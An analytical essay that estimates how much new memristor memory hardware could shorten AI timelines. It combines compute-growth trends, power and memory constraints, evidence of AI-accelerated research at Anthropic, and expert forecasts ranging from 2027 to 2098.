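Developers have increased the computation they use to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the increase comes from higher spending and a small part from cheaper chips, so a device that kept chips improving for ten more years would make AI arrive much less than ten years sooner. The size of the shift depends on how long the other sources of growth last.

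### Four sources of growth

The computation in a training run depends on how much the developer spends and how much computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

Part of the growth in cost comes from longer training runs, which occupy the same chips for more time. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened 1.53-fold a year since 2018. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.53 leaves about 2.3-fold annual growth in spending on the chips in use at any one time.

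Effective compute also grows as algorithms improve, but the rate of that improvement is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates models on a single scale of capability, on which models with the same training compute improve by 0.297 points a year and multiplying the compute by e (about 2.72) adds 0.168 points. A year of better algorithms therefore has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Other versions of the calculation give factors from 1 to 50.

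The table uses a factor of 3, the rate Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast. The factors multiply, so each share is a fraction of the logarithm of total growth.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 15% |
| Spending on chips in use at one time | 2.3 | – | 30% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 15% |
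| Better algorithms | 3 | 1–50 | 40% |

If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the chips' share falls to 12%, and if they improve 2-fold, it rises to 17%.

The 1.49-fold figure for chips is an average over an uneven period. Epoch AI found almost no improvement per dollar from 2023 to mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also multiplies each chip's operations by the length in bits of the numbers used, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Developers who switch to shorter numbers therefore gain more than 1.49-fold.

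Computing performance per dollar depends on prices as well as technology. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. That difference equals more than two years of chip improvement at the average rate, and it requires no new kind of device.

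### What a 32-fold gain is worth

A decade of Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, is a 32-fold gain. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a single 32-fold gain saves log(32)/log(g) years. The table gives the result for different values of g.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 30× | 1.0 year |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 1.3 years |
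| The same, with no further lengthening of runs | 9.8× | 1.5 years |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms fixed | 5× | 2.2 years |
| Chip price-performance and algorithms 3× | 4.5× | 2.3 years |
| Chip price-performance and algorithms 2× | 3× | 3.2 years |
| Chip price-performance only | 1.49× | 8.7 years |

So the gain is worth most of a decade only if everything except chips has stopped improving.

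Memristors might instead take over after ordinary chips stop improving, as Williams intended. If ordinary chips stopped improving today and nothing replaced them, a milestone that was ten years away would take 11.7 years, assuming spending, run lengths and algorithms kept growing at their present rates. If only algorithms kept improving, at 3-fold a year, a milestone that needed ten years of better chips and algorithms would take 13.6 years. A device that restored the old rate of chip improvement would prevent these delays of 1.7 and 3.6 years.

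The longer delay is more realistic over a decade, because spending cannot keep growing at its present rate. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $276 trillion after ten years of 3.5-fold annual growth, more than twice the world's annual output.

These calculations treat hardware and algorithms as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence that they are not. Most of the gain in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 may come from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so some of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms came from the growth of compute.

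New hardware would be more valuable if algorithmic progress depended on growth in compute. In the extreme case, where algorithms improve only because compute grows, a 32-fold hardware gain would also lead to better algorithms and save 2.2 years instead of 1.3. If hardware growth stopped, algorithmic progress would slow too.

### The case that growth slows by about 2030

Training runs may stop getting longer first. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins. Starting earlier allows a longer run but means using worse technology. If the technology improves by a factor of g a year, the best run length is 1/ln(g) years, or about eight months if chips and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027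 if runs stop lengthening. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

But chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Once training runs stop getting longer, a developer that wanted fivefold annual growth in training compute would have to double its share of the world's AI chips every year. Starting from 3%, it would need nearly all of them after five years.

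Electricity also limits growth in training compute. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year for five more years, a run will take 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about 170 gigawatts to finish that run in six months, which is about a third of average US electricity generation. Chips four times as efficient would still need 43 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt and take about two years to build. Epoch AI writes that its trends appear set to continue through 2030, but for training compute this looks optimistic unless chips become far more efficient.

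The next very large sites also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and expects Meta's Hyperion to have that of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the largest site would grow a little over twofold a year. Developers can give more of each site to one training run, until the run takes up the whole site, or connect several sites.

Memory is scarce as well. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and in October 2025 SK hynix said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Two months later Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply AI customers. RRAM could add a separate source of memory even if it were no faster than DRAM, because manufacturers can build it above ordinary transistors in factories that do not make DRAM.

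If power is the limit, a new device helps only if it does more computation per joule, not if it just makes chips cheaper. IBM's HERMES, which only runs trained networks, is at best about 3.5 times as efficient as an H100. A developer that uses half its power to run models could move all of that work to chips 3.5 times as efficient, give the saved power to training, and train with about 1.7 times as much computation. That is a little over two months of growth at 15-fold a year, or about four months at 4.5-fold. To shorten timelines by years, memristors would need much larger energy savings than chips have so far demonstrated.

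Conventional systems are also getting better at running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the supply of 8-bit computation grew 2.6-fold. So these systems can still get considerably more useful work from the same amount of arithmetic without a new kind of memory.

### The case that AI research matters more

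The alternative view is that AI systems will speed up their own development before new hardware can matter. The strongest evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) follows an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own index of AI capability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

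METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. With AI's contribution alone, progress would be about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7 times as fast as before. If the logarithm of effective compute grows about twice as fast when the rate of progress on the index doubles, a 32-fold hardware gain saves about eight months instead of 1.3 years.

The evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most informative evidence before publication, so outsiders cannot check it. The evidence covers only one company, and Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding does not necessarily contradict METR, because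 a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing training compute any faster.

One of METR's figures suggests that hardware still matters. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, while the pace of progress increased only 1.9-fold. They may have overestimated their productivity, but faster researchers also still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. However, METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

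AI systems that assist with research also need hardware. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at ordinary customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. If research comes to depend on running millions of AI agents, cheaper compute for running them could speed up algorithmic progress even if training compute stays the same. Memristors might contribute more this way than by making training cheaper.

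### What forecasters use instead of brains

The main replacement for brain comparisons is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete in a given share of attempts. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Naam, the horizon at 80% success rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Forecasters extend this trend to the length at which they think AI could replace programmers or researchers.

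Like the brain estimates, this method is weak because nobody knows what threshold AI must reach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They also noted strong disagreement over how fast the horizon will grow as effective compute increases. They now prefer to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and also use AI companies' revenue.

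The group extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, it will reach 8 in two years, and engineers will be nine times as fast as without AI. The group's model still includes effective compute, but they now base the amount required on measurements of AI systems, whereas Cotra based it on the brain.

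Naam objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. From data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an expert may finish a task up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

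### Dates from 2027 to 2098

The AI Futures Project has the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They roughly define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

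The METR report was the main reason for the change. The group got a date of late 2027 by extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI can do, and mid-2028 by extending employees' reports of their productivity. Its full model gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the simulations that matched METR's 1.7-fold acceleration. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of acceleration that large by November 2026.

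The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. Three months after that, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

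Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The 56-year difference between such similar questions is a reason not to rely heavily on either date. The survey also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

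Recent AI progress suggests shorter timelines than the surveys do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This does not settle dates in the 2040s, but the panel's medians are probably somewhat late.

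### How long a new memory takes

Memory technologies usually take around a decade to get from the laboratory to volume production, although the range is wide.

| Memory | Early demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked flash | Toshiba, 2007 | Samsung, 2013 | 6 |
| Oxide RRAM | Samsung, 2004 | Panasonic, 2013 | 9 |
| Magnetic memory | Room-temperature magnetic cells, 1995 | Freescale, 2006 | 11 |
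| Phase-change memory | 256-bit chip, 1970 | Phone memory, about 2010 | 40 |

Stacked flash had the advantage of an existing market and familiar materials. Panasonic's RRAM took nine years to reach 64 kilobytes, and large memories for AI are still some way off. Nvidia's B300 has 192,000 times as much fast memory as Nordic's wireless chip has RRAM. Just 72 of SanDisk and Toshiba's experimental 2013 RRAM chips would hold as much as a B300, so the obstacle is making such dense chips cheaply and reliably.

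A new memory can take years to reach AI systems after it enters volume production. Nvidia first used high-bandwidth memory in 2016, three years after SK hynix first made it. A new memristor that worked in a laboratory in 2027 might therefore reach large AI systems between 2036 and 2041 if it developed as quickly as stacked flash or magnetic memory. RRAM's existing production lines could shorten that time. The next table assumes it does so in 2037.

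| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Years with memristors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 0 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every task done better and more cheaply | 2042 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | 10 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 13 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation automated | 2098 | 61 |

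On the shortest AI timelines, memristors arrive about ten years too late. Memristors would have no effect on when AI arrives even if the AI Futures Project's forecast is wrong by five years.

Spending on training will probably be growing much more slowly by 2037, so a 32-fold hardware gain could bring human-level AI forward by the 2.3 to 3.2 years shown in the earlier table. That would move the panel's date from 2050 to about 2047. The shift would be larger if algorithmic progress had also slowed, and smaller if human-level AI required an idea that more computation does not help anyone find.

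A panel member who gave 2050 may also have assumed that chips would keep improving in some way. In that case, memristors would prevent a delay rather than bring the date forward. Memristors also cannot affect cases where AI arrives before 2037, and a forecaster with a median of 2050 may give those a substantial probability.

### If AI develops the devices

AI could shorten the development of memristors by searching for better materials, designing circuits and finding the causes of manufacturing faults. Manufacturers would still need time to build factories, install equipment and test whether cells keep their contents for years, although they can speed up the tests by heating the chips.

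Suppose a new memory device needs six years of research and four years of testing and factory construction. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls from ten years to 4.6. A superhuman AI researcher that arrived at the end of 2027 could then have the device in production by the middle of 2032. To get below four years, AI would also have to speed up testing and construction.

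The same AI could improve algorithms immediately, on existing computers. It could also speed up progress in flash, DRAM and GPUs, which memristors would have to compete with.

Memristors designed by an AI could not bring forward the arrival of that AI, which would have to exist first, but they could affect what happened afterward. If memory and power limited how many AI systems a company could run, a device that delivered 32 times as much useful computation from the same power, with enough memory to match, would let the company run 32 times as many.
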